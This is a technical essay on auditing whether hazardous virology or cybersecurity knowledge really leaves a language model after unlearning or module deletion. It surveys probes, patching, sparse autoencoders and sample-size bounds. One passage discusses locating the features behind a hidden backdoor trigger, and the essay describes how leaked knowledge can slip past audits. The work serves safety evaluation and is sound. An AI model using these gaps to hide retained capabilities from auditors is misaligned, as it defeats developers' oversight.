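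A linear probe can miss information that a more powerful decoder would find. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) instead trains a decoder at every layer of an unlearned language model to write out the answers the model was supposed to forget. Each decoder starts as a copy of the model's own decoder, trains on some of the forgotten questions and is tested on others. The paper points out that a model could fail every multiple-choice question while a decoder could still recover the answers from the model's activations. But a more powerful decoder also learns more from its own training data, so its success is weaker evidence that the model still holds the answers.

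Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task, the researcher gives each word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The network has learned nothing about these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. If a probe scores 92% on the real task and 85% on the control, little of its success depends on what the network represents. Testing the virus probe only on viruses it wasn't trained on also rules out simple memorisation.

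### Why a probe needs a filtered model

Even a probe that has memorised nothing may be detecting general knowledge. A model trained without virology papers may still have learned from news and health advice that influenza makes people cough. Many viruses that infect the airways have RNA genomes, so a probe could learn to predict an RNA genome from the fact that a virus causes a cough. It would then score well above chance on new viruses even though the model had learned nothing about their genomes.

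The probe can pick up this shortcut because the auditor trains it with the right answers. Probe accuracy on the filtered model shows how well a probe can do using such clues. The accuracies below are invented, and assume the auditor trained a separate probe on each model with the same examples. Chance is 50%.

| | Full model | Ablated model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this passage about viruses? | 98% | 97% | 97% |
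| Genome type, model A | 90% | 74% | 72% |
| Genome type, model B | 90% | 84% | 72% |
| Genome type, model C | 90% | 60% | 72% |

General vocabulary is enough to recognise the subject of a passage, so the high scores on the first task are not evidence of leakage. On the genome task, where chance is 50%, model A scored 74%, only 2 points above the filtered model. With 400 viruses in the test, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the difference could easily be luck.

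Model B is different. The formula suggested for the T and V test gives

retained share = (84 − 72) ÷ (90 − 72) = 67%

so the ablated model represents two thirds of what the full model's probe could read beyond general clues. That is good evidence of leakage, though accuracy isn't a direct measure of knowledge and the 67% is only a rough guide. An auditor should also repeat the comparison with several filtered models, since two runs on the same data can arrange their activations differently.

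Model C scores below the filtered model, probably because ablation damaged features that both models had learned from general text. Model C's low score therefore can't show that its virology knowledge is gone.

*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports an example of this control in image classifiers. Probes recognised images of the class to be forgotten 98.2% of the time on the original classifier and 45.1% of the time on a classifier retrained without that class. The retrained classifier had never seen the class, but features it had learned for other classes helped the probe recognise it. Several unlearning methods reduced the classifier's accuracy on the class to zero, yet a probe could still recognise the class well. For those methods, a probe score far above 45.1% suggests incomplete removal.

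Such results are harder to interpret without the retrained model. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), researchers tried to make classifiers forget one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, by fine-tuning them on the other nine. Accuracy on the forgotten class fell to about 48% on average, with large differences between runs, but a linear probe on the classifiers' activations still scored about 90%. So did a simpler method that assigns each image to the class with the nearest average activation. The activations therefore contained more information about the class than the classifiers' outputs showed. Determining how much of the 90% came from training on the class requires knowing what a probe would score on a classifier never trained on it.

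Language models raise the same problem even when the facts are invented. TOFU tests unlearning with questions about fictitious authors. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that a model trained without the questions to be forgotten still answered a considerable share of them correctly. The paper suggests that the retained questions resemble the excluded ones closely enough for the model to infer some answers. If a filtered model can answer such questions, a probe on its activations should also beat chance.

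### Fitting the probe on knowledge the model was meant to keep

An auditor can also keep the target knowledge out of the probe's training data. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) does this with text generated from an artificial grammar. The grammar's rules expand hidden symbols into other symbols, and several rules can expand the same symbol. The researchers fine-tune a model on text that uses only some of the rules, then test whether it still represents the rules left out.

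In one test, researchers fit a linear probe to identify a hidden symbol in text that uses only the kept rules. They then replace the rule at that symbol with a deleted one and regenerate the part of the text below the symbol, leaving everything else unchanged. Because the probe was fitted without any deleted rules, it can succeed only if the model still represents the symbol, and does so in the same way as in the original text.

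In a virology audit, the auditor could train the probe on facts about bacteria and test it on the same kind of facts about viruses. This resembles Deeb and Roger's relearning test, in which the training facts don't help with the test facts. The auditor would still need a filtered model for comparison, because a model may generalise from bacteria to viruses. A low score would also be ambiguous, since the ablated model might still represent the viral facts in a form the probe wasn't trained to detect.

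### What linear methods can't rule out

Even if linear probes score the same on the ablated and filtered models at every layer, the ablated model may still hold the information in a form that no linear probe can detect.

Take two activations that are each either 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. When they are equal, the virus has a DNA genome, and when they differ, it has RNA. Each activation is 1 half the time for both kinds of virus, so neither is any use alone. Nor does a weighted sum help. A linear probe trained in the usual way ends up with weights of zero and guesses. But two MLP neurons can recover the answer exactly:

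max(0, h₁ + h₂) + max(0, −h₁ − h₂)

This value is 2 when the activations are equal and 0 when they differ. A later layer could therefore use information that the probe does not detect.

The same limit applies to methods that erase information. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues gave a formula for removing a concept from activations so that no linear classifier can recover it. In the example above, both kinds of virus have the same average activations, so such a method would find nothing to erase. LEACE also edits activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged, so a developer who published the weights would be relying on users to keep the erasing step.

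A more basic limit is that probes read only what the network computes for the inputs an auditor gives it. Retained parameters in a late layer could hold a fact without that fact ever affecting the computation, because the module neurons that used to trigger it are gone. No probe, however powerful, would find that fact in the ablated model unless the auditor supplied the missing trigger.

### Activation patching

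Activation patching copies activations from one network run into another run and measures how the output changes. Causal tracing, which Hase and colleagues tested, is one version. An auditor who has both the full and the ablated model can easily patch between them because they share all the parameters that the ablated model retains. Patching between the ablated model and a filtered one would make little sense, since separately trained networks generally use different directions for the same feature.

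A useful experiment would switch the module on in only the first few blocks. Suppose a 16-block model gives the right answer to a virology question a probability of 0.80 with the module and 0.10 without it. With the module on in only the first four blocks, the probability is 0.60. The module's early neurons may have written the answer into the residual stream, or something simpler, such as "this is a question about herpesviruses", that led later retained layers to supply the answer.

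A probe just after the fourth block could help show whether the module or the later blocks supplied the answer. If the probe can already read the answer there, the module probably supplied it. If the answer becomes readable only a few blocks later, those blocks probably added it, which would mean the retained parameters hold knowledge that the ablated model never shows. But the answer might have been there all along in a form the probe couldn't read, so the auditor should try a more powerful decoder before drawing this conclusion.

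Roland and colleagues gradually turned up the output of one GRAM module from zero to full strength. Performance in the module's domain returned to the baseline level, while general performance stayed the same. Restoring the whole module was therefore enough to restore the capability, but this result can't separate the two explanations, because the core could have been supplying part of the knowledge once the module was running.

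Results from REX, a method that moves knowledge into new experts, show how much a module's measured effect can depend on the rest of the network. Reattaching the module to the finished Qwen3.5 model raised the biosecurity score by 48.4 points, which Jin and colleagues take as evidence that the module stores the knowledge. But removing the same module before the cleanup lowered the score by only 18.9 points. The module did not change between the two measurements, but the cleanup lowered the score of the model without it by another 30.5 points. The module may hold a second copy of the knowledge that the cleanup suppressed, or it may make that knowledge usable again in the retained parameters.

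#### False positives from patching a direction

Researchers often patch a single direction in the activations instead of a whole layer to try to find where a network represents a concept. Makelov and colleagues warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) that such a patch can change the output even if the network doesn't use that direction to represent the concept.

Two activations are enough to see how. The first is 1 for a virus and −1 for a bacterium, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0 in ordinary use, but later layers would respond if it changed. Say the output simply equals the second activation. The two kinds of input then give

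virus: (1, 0), output 0

bacterium: (−1, 0), output 0

The network doesn't distinguish them in its output. Now the auditor takes the bacterium run and patches only the diagonal direction, in which both activations rise together. The bacterium's part along the diagonal is (−0.5, −0.5), and the rest is (−0.5, 0.5). The virus's part along the diagonal is (0.5, 0.5). Swapping it in gives

(−0.5, 0.5) + (0.5, 0.5) = (0, 1), output 1

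The network does not use the diagonal to tell viruses from bacteria, even though patching along it changed the output. The patch moved information from an activation that has no effect on the output into one that never carried that information. Patching either activation separately would not have changed the output.

In an audit, this error would make an ablated model seem to use virology knowledge that has no effect on its behaviour. An auditor can guard against it by patching whole activations as well as single directions, and by checking that the patched values resemble those the network normally produces. The patched values in this example fail that check, because the second activation is never 1 in normal use.

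### When other layers compensate

Removing part of a network can change what the other parts do. In language models, the other parts can compensate for the loss immediately, without any training. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) called this self-repair the Hydra effect, in a paper of that name.

Blocks add their outputs to the residual stream, so we can estimate how much each one contributes to a token's score. Suppose the module adds 2.0 to the right answer's score and a later retained layer adds 0.5, for a total of 2.5. If the later layer adds 1.7 after the module is ablated, the total falls by only 0.8, even though the module had been contributing 2.0.

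The later layer may be compensating because it holds a second copy of the fact, or because it had been reducing a confident prediction and stopped when the confidence disappeared. Normalisation can have a similar effect, because it rescales the whole stream, so removing one large term makes the remaining terms count for more. Compensation is therefore a reason to check the later layer for leakage, but doesn't prove it.

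Even if some components compensate for the loss of others, the outputs of an ablated and a filtered model can still be compared, since the ablated model's loss already includes any compensation. But an auditor who searches the retained parameters one component at a time can miss knowledge. If two attention heads hold the same fact and either can supply it, removing one changes nothing, and the auditor will clear both. A model the size of SGTM's Wikipedia model, with 16 blocks, 31 retained heads and one MLP per block, has 512 such components and 130,816 pairs. The auditor could test every pair, but there are soon too many larger groups to test, and there are even more individual neurons than components.

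The way an auditor removes a component also matters, because setting its output to zero can give later layers input unlike anything they saw in training. Replacing the output with its average over many texts is less disruptive, because it removes what is specific to the current text and keeps the usual level. An auditor could replace the whole module's output this way. If the model performs better at virology with the average output than with zero, then zeroing had disrupted some knowledge that the retained parameters still held. The average should come from general text, since an average over virology papers would carry information about the topic.

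### Sparse autoencoders

Probes look for properties the auditor has thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find features without being told what to look for. It rebuilds a network's activations as a sum of directions, few of which are in use at a time. In the notation of *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), slightly simplified, it rebuilds the activations x as

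x̂ = b + Σ zₖ dₖ, with zₖ = max(0, wₖ·(x − b) + βₖ)

Each dₖ is a feature's direction, and zₖ is how strongly the feature is active. The other letters are trained parameters. SAEs often have many more features than the network has activations. The larger number is meant to separate features that superposition has mixed together. *LLM Forensics* (2026) uses autoencoders with about 65,000 features for a one-billion-parameter language model.

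To audit an ablated model, a researcher would train an SAE on its activations and find the features that respond more to virology than to other biology. They would then read the passages that activate those features most, and ablate the features to see whether the model gets worse at virology. A feature that responds to viral replication and affects the model's predictions about it would be a sign of leakage if a filtered model had no similar feature.

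The SAE's reconstruction x̂ is never exact, and no feature captures what is in the difference x − x̂. SAEs learn to reconstruct typical activations, so an SAE trained mostly on general text is unlikely to learn features for a few traces of virology. The auditor can check for this by replacing x with x̂ while the model runs. If the loss rises more on virology than on general text, the SAE is leaving out something the model uses for virology. Training the SAE on a lot of virology text would help, but it might then learn features that track the vocabulary of virology papers and have little to do with knowledge of viruses.

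Even when an SAE has the relevant feature, the auditor may look for it in the wrong place. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared two ways of judging what a feature does: reading it at the last position of the prompt, and estimating the effect of ablating it everywhere. The reading often implied almost no effect when the estimated effect of ablation was noticeable, nearly always because the feature was never active at the last position. For example, a feature for a virus's name could be active only at the name and influence the answer through attention. In another 11 to 24% of the pairs examined, the two measures had opposite signs.

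The opposite mistake is to pick a feature because it seems important when it isn't. *LLM Forensics* looks for the features that control a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves. In one case, the change involved French output, and some late-layer features scored highly on a quick estimate of importance because they helped produce French words. Intervening on them didn't control the backdoor. Similarly, a late feature in an ablated model might help produce "capsid" after earlier layers have processed the prompt and determined that the word is needed. Its presence would show that the model can produce the word, but not that the weights still contain any knowledge of virology.

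Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points can also learn different features. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tests matches between such SAEs on a vision encoder by ablating a feature in one SAE and its counterpart in the other, then comparing how the encoder's output changes. Comparing an ablated model with a filtered one is harder because the networks differ as well as the SAEs. A missing counterpart might mean that the filtered model lacks the knowledge, or only that its SAE split the knowledge into different features.

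### Taking the weights apart

All these tools work with activations, but absence is a claim about parameters. Parameter decomposition, a line of research that began in 2025, applies to the parameters themselves. It writes a network's weights as a sum

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

and trains the components so that any one input needs only a few of them. If the method works, each component corresponds to something the network does. The input is the set of weights and a collection of text, and the output is a list of components along with the inputs that need each one. An auditor could then look for components that the ablated model needs for virology and little else.

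If the components add up exactly to the original weights, they leave out no part of the network, which is a clear advantage over an SAE. A component can also span many neurons, so it could contain a fact that superposition has scattered over a layer.

But many different sums give the same weights. For any matrix C, the components P₁ + C and P₂ − C add up to the same total as P₁ and P₂. The method chooses between them by a rule, such as preferring simple components or as few active ones as possible, and the rule may not match how the network stores knowledge. The method might split one fact between several components, or combine a little virology with a lot of general biology in one. A component needed only for poxviruses will also look unused if the text used in the analysis includes nothing about them. Researchers first demonstrated these methods on toy networks, and success there doesn't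 show that they would find a small amount of leaked knowledge in a large language model.

### What researchers have looked at so far

Most internal tests of removal have examined models after unlearning. Hong and colleagues found that common unlearning methods left the parameter vectors for particular concepts almost unchanged. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion, and Cloud and colleagues cite it as evidence that unwanted concepts are easier to bypass than to remove from a model's weights. These studies give good reason to distrust unlearning, but they don't show what remains after a developer deletes a module that was part of the model from the start.

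There is very little evidence about what interpretability tools can show about the remaining weights. A short search found no study that had applied probes, activation patching or sparse autoencoders to a filtered or gradient-routed language model. Existing internal measurements cover other things. Shilov and colleagues' gradient norms show which parameters a text would change, and Jin and colleagues' routing mass shows which experts process it. Wybitul and colleagues measured how separately their models represented biology, but with the modules still in place. The California experiment comes closest, but it looked for knowledge where the knowledge was supposed to be.

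SGTM's Wikipedia models would be a good starting point because Shilov and colleagues have published their code and their experiment already includes filtered models of the same size. The models are too small to evaluate on WMDP, but a probe can detect facts that a model represents even if the model can't answer questions about them. An auditor could probe for distinctions that appear mainly in the biology articles and compare the ablated model with both filtered models at every layer.

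An auditor could also use the bilingual experiment to measure how sensitive these tools are. Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models with increasing amounts of Spanish, and running the same probe on each would show the smallest amount it detects. If the probe can't distinguish a model trained on a million Spanish tokens from one trained on none, then finding no Spanish in the ablated model can't rule out leakage of that size. It also couldn't rule out the leakage they estimated for one of their SGTM models, which was equivalent to training on 965,000 Spanish tokens.

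## Whether the module holds more than its target knowledge

A model can pass every test for the absence of virology even if the module removed from it held much more than virology. Deleting such a module takes useful knowledge away from users of the public version, and switching it on gives a customer knowledge that the developer never cleared them to have. An auditor can measure both effects, though the measurements are easy to misread. The auditor measures the public's loss by removing the module and testing the model on other subjects, and the customer's gain by adding the module to a model that lacks those subjects.

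### What one virology module took with it

Cloud and colleagues trained their virology model on about 13 billion tokens of educational web pages and roughly half of a collection of virology papers. They then deleted the module, repaired the model on web text and retrained it on two virology papers. These are its losses on text it hadn't trained on:

| Test text | Before deletion | Module deleted | After repair and retraining |
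|---|---|---|---|
| Virology papers | 2.596 | 4.283 (+1.687) | 2.778 (+0.182) |
| Virology papers, leaving out the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 (+1.638) | 2.738 (+0.171) |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 (+1.939) | 2.957 (+0.032) |

Deletion cut the typical probability of the right token from 7.5% to 1.4% on virology and from 5.4% to 0.8% on web text. Taken alone, the middle column suggests that the module held more general knowledge than virology knowledge.

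The repair makes it unlikely that the module held more than its target knowledge. It used 32 steps of 128 passages, each 1,024 tokens long, or about 4.2 million tokens in total. That is 0.03% of the original training text, yet it removed 98% of the rise on web text. No model could learn so much English from so little text, so the retained parameters must already have held most of the general knowledge. Those parameters had always run with the module's neurons, so deleting the neurons probably gave later layers input they couldn't use.

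The remaining 0.032 doesn't measure the module's general knowledge either. The module's neurons had trained on general text along with all the other neurons, so the module probably learned some of it. The repair may have retaught part of what it learned, and anything the retained parameters also held would not have shown up as a loss.

Unequal repair may also explain part of the gap between 0.182 and 0.032. The repair used 4.2 million tokens of web text but only two virology papers, so some of the remaining virology loss may be damage that the web text couldn't repair. As a control for both problems, an auditor could delete 80 ordinary neurons from each of the same layers, repair the model in the same way and compare the losses.

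Sample stories from the smaller models show the difference between damage and missing knowledge. Cloud and colleagues gave each model an opening about a big oak tree. The model trained without forest stories made the oak a character named Bob, who goes to a shop to buy thread. Its story was fluent but showed no knowledge of what an oak tree is. The ablated model wrote about squirrels on a branch, but its sentences often broke down right after "the", where a noun should come. In these samples, ablation had damaged the model's general grammar and left some forest associations in place.

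### Removing random experts instead

The effect of deleting a module is easier to interpret when compared with the effect of deleting something else of the same size. Jin and colleagues made this comparison for REX, the method that copies knowledge into added experts, using the biosecurity module in Intern-S2. They left the module in place and removed eight randomly chosen original experts from each layer, repeating this with five random draws.

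| Removed from Intern-S2 | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.4% | 83.2% |
| Random original experts | 78.9% ± 0.9 | 82.4% ± 0.2 |
| The module | 64.3% | 82.3% |

The biosecurity scores show that the module's effect doesn't come from its size alone, but the MMLU scores are better evidence of whether it holds only its target knowledge. MMLU is a broad set of exam questions, and removing the module lowered the score by about one point, much the same as removing random experts. By that measure, the module is no more important to general knowledge than a random group of eight experts per layer, though this doesn't show that it holds none.

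The module probably holds a good deal besides its target knowledge. On general text, it received 20.2% of the routing mass, whereas eight average experts out of 264 would receive about 3%. Removing it still did little harm, presumably because its experts began as copies of original experts that stayed in the model. Training on general text had also run without the module, so the original experts had learned to process it without the module's help. Deleting the module therefore reveals only the knowledge in it that the rest of the model can't supply.

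Random experts are also an easy comparison, since most of them do little on biosecurity text. A harder comparison would remove the original experts that the router uses most for biosecurity text, or those it favours for another subject, such as law.

### Adding the module back

Reattaching the module to the excised and cleaned Qwen3.5 raised its biosecurity score from 32.4% to 80.8%. Some of that knowledge may have been in the retained parameters, where the cleanup had suppressed it. An auditor checking whether the module holds only its target knowledge would look at which other abilities returned. The table gives the gains in percentage points. ARC-C tests school science, HellaSwag tests predicting how an everyday passage continues, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

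| Module and model | Target domain | MMLU | ARC-C | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, Qwen3.5 | 48.4 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Biosecurity, Intern-S2 | 32.3 | 1.4 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 1.0 |
| Biosecurity, Gemma 4 | 37.4 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 0.4 | 3.1 |
| Cybersecurity, Qwen3.5 | 18.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Cybersecurity, Intern-S2 | 26.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Cybersecurity, Gemma 4 | 9.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 9.5 |

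Jin and colleagues report a median change of 0.6 points on the general tests, counting results from both before and after fine-tuning. Despite this small median, Gemma's cybersecurity module (last row) restored as many points in school mathematics as in cybersecurity.

After fine-tuning, removing that module lowered the mathematics score by only 2.2 points but the cybersecurity score by 11.1, so the mathematics was probably not stored in the module. As with the virology model, a little more training seems to have repaired general damage while the difference in target knowledge remained.

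The table has no column for the other hazardous domain. A developer selling access by domain would want to know whether the biosecurity module also restores any cybersecurity knowledge, and the general tests can't show that.

### Sorting the losses by subject

A small average loss can also hide a large loss in a few subjects. Jin and colleagues split MMLU into ten biology and health subjects, which make up 15% of the questions, and the rest. The table compares the original models with the versions that had their biosecurity module removed and went through the cleanup.

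| | Biology and health | Other subjects | Share of the total fall from biology and health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 86.9% → 66.9% | 81.7% → 79.0% | 57% |
| Intern-S2 | 88.7% → 68.2% | 84.4% → 83.2% | 75% |
| Gemma 4 | 81.5% → 59.8% | 73.1% → 70.3% | 58% |

The share weights each fall by its number of questions. For Qwen3.5, this gives

(0.15 × 20.0) ÷ (0.15 × 20.0 + 0.85 × 2.7) = 57%

If the loss were spread evenly, the ten subjects would account for 15% of it, so most of what these models lost was close to the target. Some of it may belong to the target itself, because MMLU's virology questions are presumably among the ten subjects. In the cybersecurity runs, four computer science subjects with only 3% of the questions accounted for 27 to 46% of the fall, but most of it came from other subjects.

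But these falls combine the effects of three steps, so they don't show what the module held. Intern-S2's overall MMLU score went from 85.0% to 83.2% during relocation, to 82.3% when the module was removed, and to 81.0% after the cleanup. Removing the module therefore lowered the score by about one point. If that whole point came from the ten subjects, and the others didn't improve, the score on those ten would have fallen by about 6.7 points (1 ÷ 0.15). So removing the module explains at most a third of the 20.5 points they lost.

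When Jin and colleagues applied the same cleanup to the original Intern-S2, it still scored 85.8% in these subjects. They conclude that excision removes neighbouring knowledge that cleanup leaves in place. But relocation lowered the overall score by 1.8 points, and the arithmetic suggests that it accounts for at least as much of the loss as excision does. To settle this, they would need to compare the scores for each subject immediately before and after removing the module.

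### Reading a module-by-domain table

When a model has several modules, the auditor can switch on one at a time and test every domain. Roland and colleagues did this with GRAM on children's stories. They tested the core alone and the core with each of four topic modules on five kinds of story, giving 25 results. To judge whether a module holds more than its target knowledge, the auditor needs the results where the module and the story's topic differ, since the matching results only show what GRAM keeps.

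With only the alien module on, GRAM did no better on deadline stories (0.61) than a filtered model trained on alien stories but not deadline stories (0.65). The core and the alien module together therefore gave GRAM no more knowledge of deadlines than alien and general stories can teach.

To find out what the module contributed, the auditor also needs the core's score with every module off. The compute ratios below are invented and show two modules tested outside their target domains.

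| | Nuclear physics | Lisp code |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM, no module on | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| GRAM, virology module on | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| GRAM, cybersecurity module on | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Filtered model, general text only | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Filtered model, general text and virology | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Filtered model, general text and cybersecurity | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The virology module raises the score on nuclear physics by 0.08, and the cybersecurity module raises the score on Lisp by the same amount. But training on cybersecurity text also makes a filtered model better at Lisp. Subtracting the filtered models' gain gives the excess:

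virology module on nuclear physics: (0.50 − 0.42) − (0.44 − 0.43) = 0.07

cybersecurity module on Lisp: (0.43 − 0.35) − (0.44 − 0.36) = 0.00

Only the virology module seems to hold more than its target knowledge. It may also hold knowledge of nuclear physics, or general scientific knowledge that helps with physics papers.

An average over removed domains would barely change in such a case. In a table with GRAM's five configurations, an excess of 0.2 in one cell raises the average by about 0.013. An auditor should therefore check each cell separately, starting with the pairs of domains that would be most dangerous together.

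Some transfer between domains happens regardless of what the modules hold. Roland and colleagues suggest that GRAM does well on the domains it keeps partly because it trained on all of them, while each filtered model trained on at most one. In the larger GRAM model, half of the specialist batches trained the core, so some of what the model learned from them is available in every configuration.

### Running several modules together

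A customer may need more than one domain, so the modules have to work together. When Roland and colleagues switched on all four specialist domains at once, GRAM kept its virology score, while low-rank adapters got worse in every domain. GRAM's result surprised the researchers because, with full labels, the model had never trained with all its modules on. They don't have a clear explanation for the difference.

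Excess knowledge in the adapters could be part of the explanation. Each adapter trains partly on general text, always on top of the same base. Suppose the base scores a common word 0.5 too low. Each adapter can learn to add 0.5, which corrects the error when that adapter runs alone. Four adapters together would add 2.0 and overshoot by 1.5. GRAM's core instead learns to predict general text with no module or with any one of them, so each module should change general predictions very little, and the combined change from four modules may still be small. An auditor could test this by measuring how each adapter alone changes the scores on general text and checking whether the changes are in the same direction.

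Good performance together is only indirect evidence that each module holds nothing beyond its target knowledge. The virology and cybersecurity modules could both hold knowledge of hacking and still work well together, and a customer with the virology module alone would get that knowledge. Two modules might also each hold part of a third subject, which would appear only when both are in use. Four modules form six pairs and four groups of three, so an auditor can test every combination that the developer plans to offer.

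### General text with the wrong label

A module can learn excess knowledge directly from mislabeled text. In a corpus of 16 billion tokens, the biology classifier that Shilov and colleagues cite would flag about 1.3 billion tokens, of which about 720 million would be harmless. Under SGTM, all the flagged text would train only the module, so the module would learn from more harmless text than hazardous text.

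The effect of mislabelling depends on which harmless text the classifier flags. If its errors are random, the retained parameters can learn the same subjects from the rest of the corpus. They then predict the mislabelled passages fairly well, so the module has little left to learn from them. But if the classifier flags nearly everything about brewing yeast, only the module learns that subject. The public version then lacks it, and a customer with access to the virology module gets it along with the virology knowledge. If the flagged text were filtered out of the training data instead, no version of the model would have it.

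The 20 tokens that Cloud and colleagues routed include "gene", "cell", "tumor" and "bacteria", which are at least as common in cancer research and school biology as in virology. Even if the program applied the rule perfectly, it would send much of general biology to the module.

A developer using SGTM can reduce such errors with a stricter threshold, which flags less harmless text but misses more virology. SGTM tolerates these misses better than filtering does, because the module can absorb some of the missed text. Shilov and colleagues apply the target label only to text the classifier is confident about and leave ambiguous text unlabelled.

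### Absorbing neighbouring subjects

Even with perfect labels, a module can absorb related text outside the target, because nothing in the self-reinforcing process that Cloud and colleagues describe limits absorption to virology. The process that helps with missed virology papers could also draw in immunology and vaccine design, so it may improve absence but reduce exclusivity.

SGTM's Wikipedia results are consistent with the module holding more than its target knowledge. The ablated model was much worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science than the weakly filtered model (62% against 93% of the compute), although both had trained on the same articles in those subjects. It was also worse at general topics, but not by enough to explain the gap. The biology module may have held some of the missing knowledge. But some of that knowledge may have been biology in medical articles, and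 ablation may have disrupted neighbouring subjects more than distant ones.

Shilov and colleagues also trained a version whose module targeted military history, which would make a good comparison. If removing the biology module reduces medical knowledge much more than removing the military history module does, the loss isn't just the effect of removing any module of that size.

A module's size also affects how much it can hold beyond its target knowledge. The strictly masked SGTM model was weak at biology even with its module in place, so the module probably had little room for other subjects. A developer who enlarges a module to serve virologists better also gives it more room to absorb neighbouring subjects.

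### Why the module can't be examined alone

The module can't be taken out of the network and tested on its own, because it isn't a complete model. A GRAM module reads a residual stream that the core has already written to, and its output affects the answer only through the parts of the core that read it. The core is on in every configuration, so the module has never worked without it. Suppose a module neuron adds 1 to a direction that later layers treat as a sign of herpesviruses. In another network, the same direction could mean something unrelated, or nothing. Even a DEMix expert, which replaces the general MLP instead of adding to it, needs the shared attention layers.

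A probe on the module's output has the same problem. If the probe detects that a passage is about hacking, the core may have written that information into the stream before the module read it.

An auditor can therefore only measure what the module adds to a particular set of retained parameters:

contribution = score with the module − score without it

If the module and the core both hold a fact, the contribution is zero and the module looks empty. If each holds half of what an answer needs, the whole answer counts as the module's contribution. The contribution also depends on the state of the retained parameters, which is why the REX module for Qwen3.5 seemed to hold much more after the cleanup than before.

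A module could even contribute a lot while holding almost no knowledge. Cloud and colleagues distinguish capabilities, the processing that a behaviour requires, from dispositions, the processing that determines whether the network engages in that behaviour. If a module held only the disposition to answer virology questions, deleting the module would stop the model from answering them and adding it back would restore the answers, even though the virology knowledge was in the core throughout.

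The auditor can vary the retained parameters so that the measurement depends less on one set of them. For example, they could add the virology module to the core with the cybersecurity module on and off, then repeat this after fine-tuning the core on general text. If the virology module still improves the model's cybersecurity performance after that fine-tuning, it more likely holds cybersecurity knowledge and is less likely to be just repairing damage.

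## What a passed audit does and does not establish

Suppose a model passes every test described so far after its virology module is removed. It predicts virology papers no better than a filtered model, it relearns the subject no faster, and probes find nothing extra in its activations. The auditor has found no difference on the questions, texts and training budgets they tried. A developer about to publish the weights also needs to know how much virology knowledge the model could still hold despite passing, and whether a model without that knowledge could still help someone do harm.

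### What 300 questions can rule out

Say the auditor asks 300 open-ended virology questions that the filtered model always gets wrong, and the ablated model gets them all wrong too. If it could really answer a share p of such questions, the chance of 300 wrong answers in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest p that is still plausible:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

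Statisticians use the rule of three for this. If something never happens in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/n, which here is 1%. The approximation works well when n is above about 30. Drug researchers apply it to side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is. Likewise, the 1% here is an upper bound, and the ablated model's true rate may be zero.

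The rule needs a test on which a model without the knowledge scores zero, so it doesn't work for multiple-choice questions. If the ablated and filtered models both score 40% on 300 such questions, the standard error of the difference is about 4 points, so one model could still have a real advantage of nearly 7 points.

The questions must also be independent. If the auditor takes five questions from each of 60 papers, and a model that knows one answer from a paper tends to know the other four, the test is closer to 60 independent trials than to 300, and the ceiling rises to about 5%.

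A more serious problem is that leaked knowledge may be concentrated in one subtopic. Suppose the ablated model can still answer every question about a subtopic that makes up 0.5% of the questions the auditor could have asked. The chance that 300 random questions all miss it is 0.995³⁰⁰, or 22%. An attacker interested in that subtopic would ask about it directly and get the answers.

The auditor can reduce this risk by sampling each topic separately. For example, if a model gets no correct answers on 50 questions from each of WMDP-Bio's six topics, the ceiling for any one topic is about 6%. Lowering that ceiling to 1% for every topic would take 1,800 questions, more than the 1,273 in the whole benchmark, so it makes sense to ask most of the questions about the most dangerous topics.

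An audit doesn't cover kinds of questions that nobody wrote, however large its sample, so someone who hasn't seen the developer's labels should write some of the questions, using other sources.

### Planting facts to measure what the audit misses

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing evidence on side effects, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a trial reports none. For a module audit, this means asking how often the test would reveal a fact that the retained parameters do hold. If that share is s, the ceiling becomes

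3 ÷ (n × s)

With 300 questions, the ceiling is 2% for a test that reveals half of the retained facts and 10% for one that reveals a tenth of them.

To measure s, the developer could plant facts before training. They would invent, say, 200 facts about imaginary viruses, such as the length of a protein, and write several documents about each of 100 of these facts. The other 100 would never appear in training. On these documents, the training program would run the whole network but update only the retained parameters, the reverse of what SGTM does with labelled text. The planted facts would then be stored outside the module, although the network might still need the module to use them, as it might with a real leak.

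After ablation, an auditor who doesn't know which facts were planted would test all 200. If they recover 60 of the planted facts and none of the others, s is 0.6, and the 1% ceiling becomes 1.7%. Even if they recover all 100, the rule of three only shows that s is above 0.97 for facts like these. Real leaks may be harder to find, particularly if the leaked facts appeared in fewer documents, so the developer should plant some facts once and others many times.

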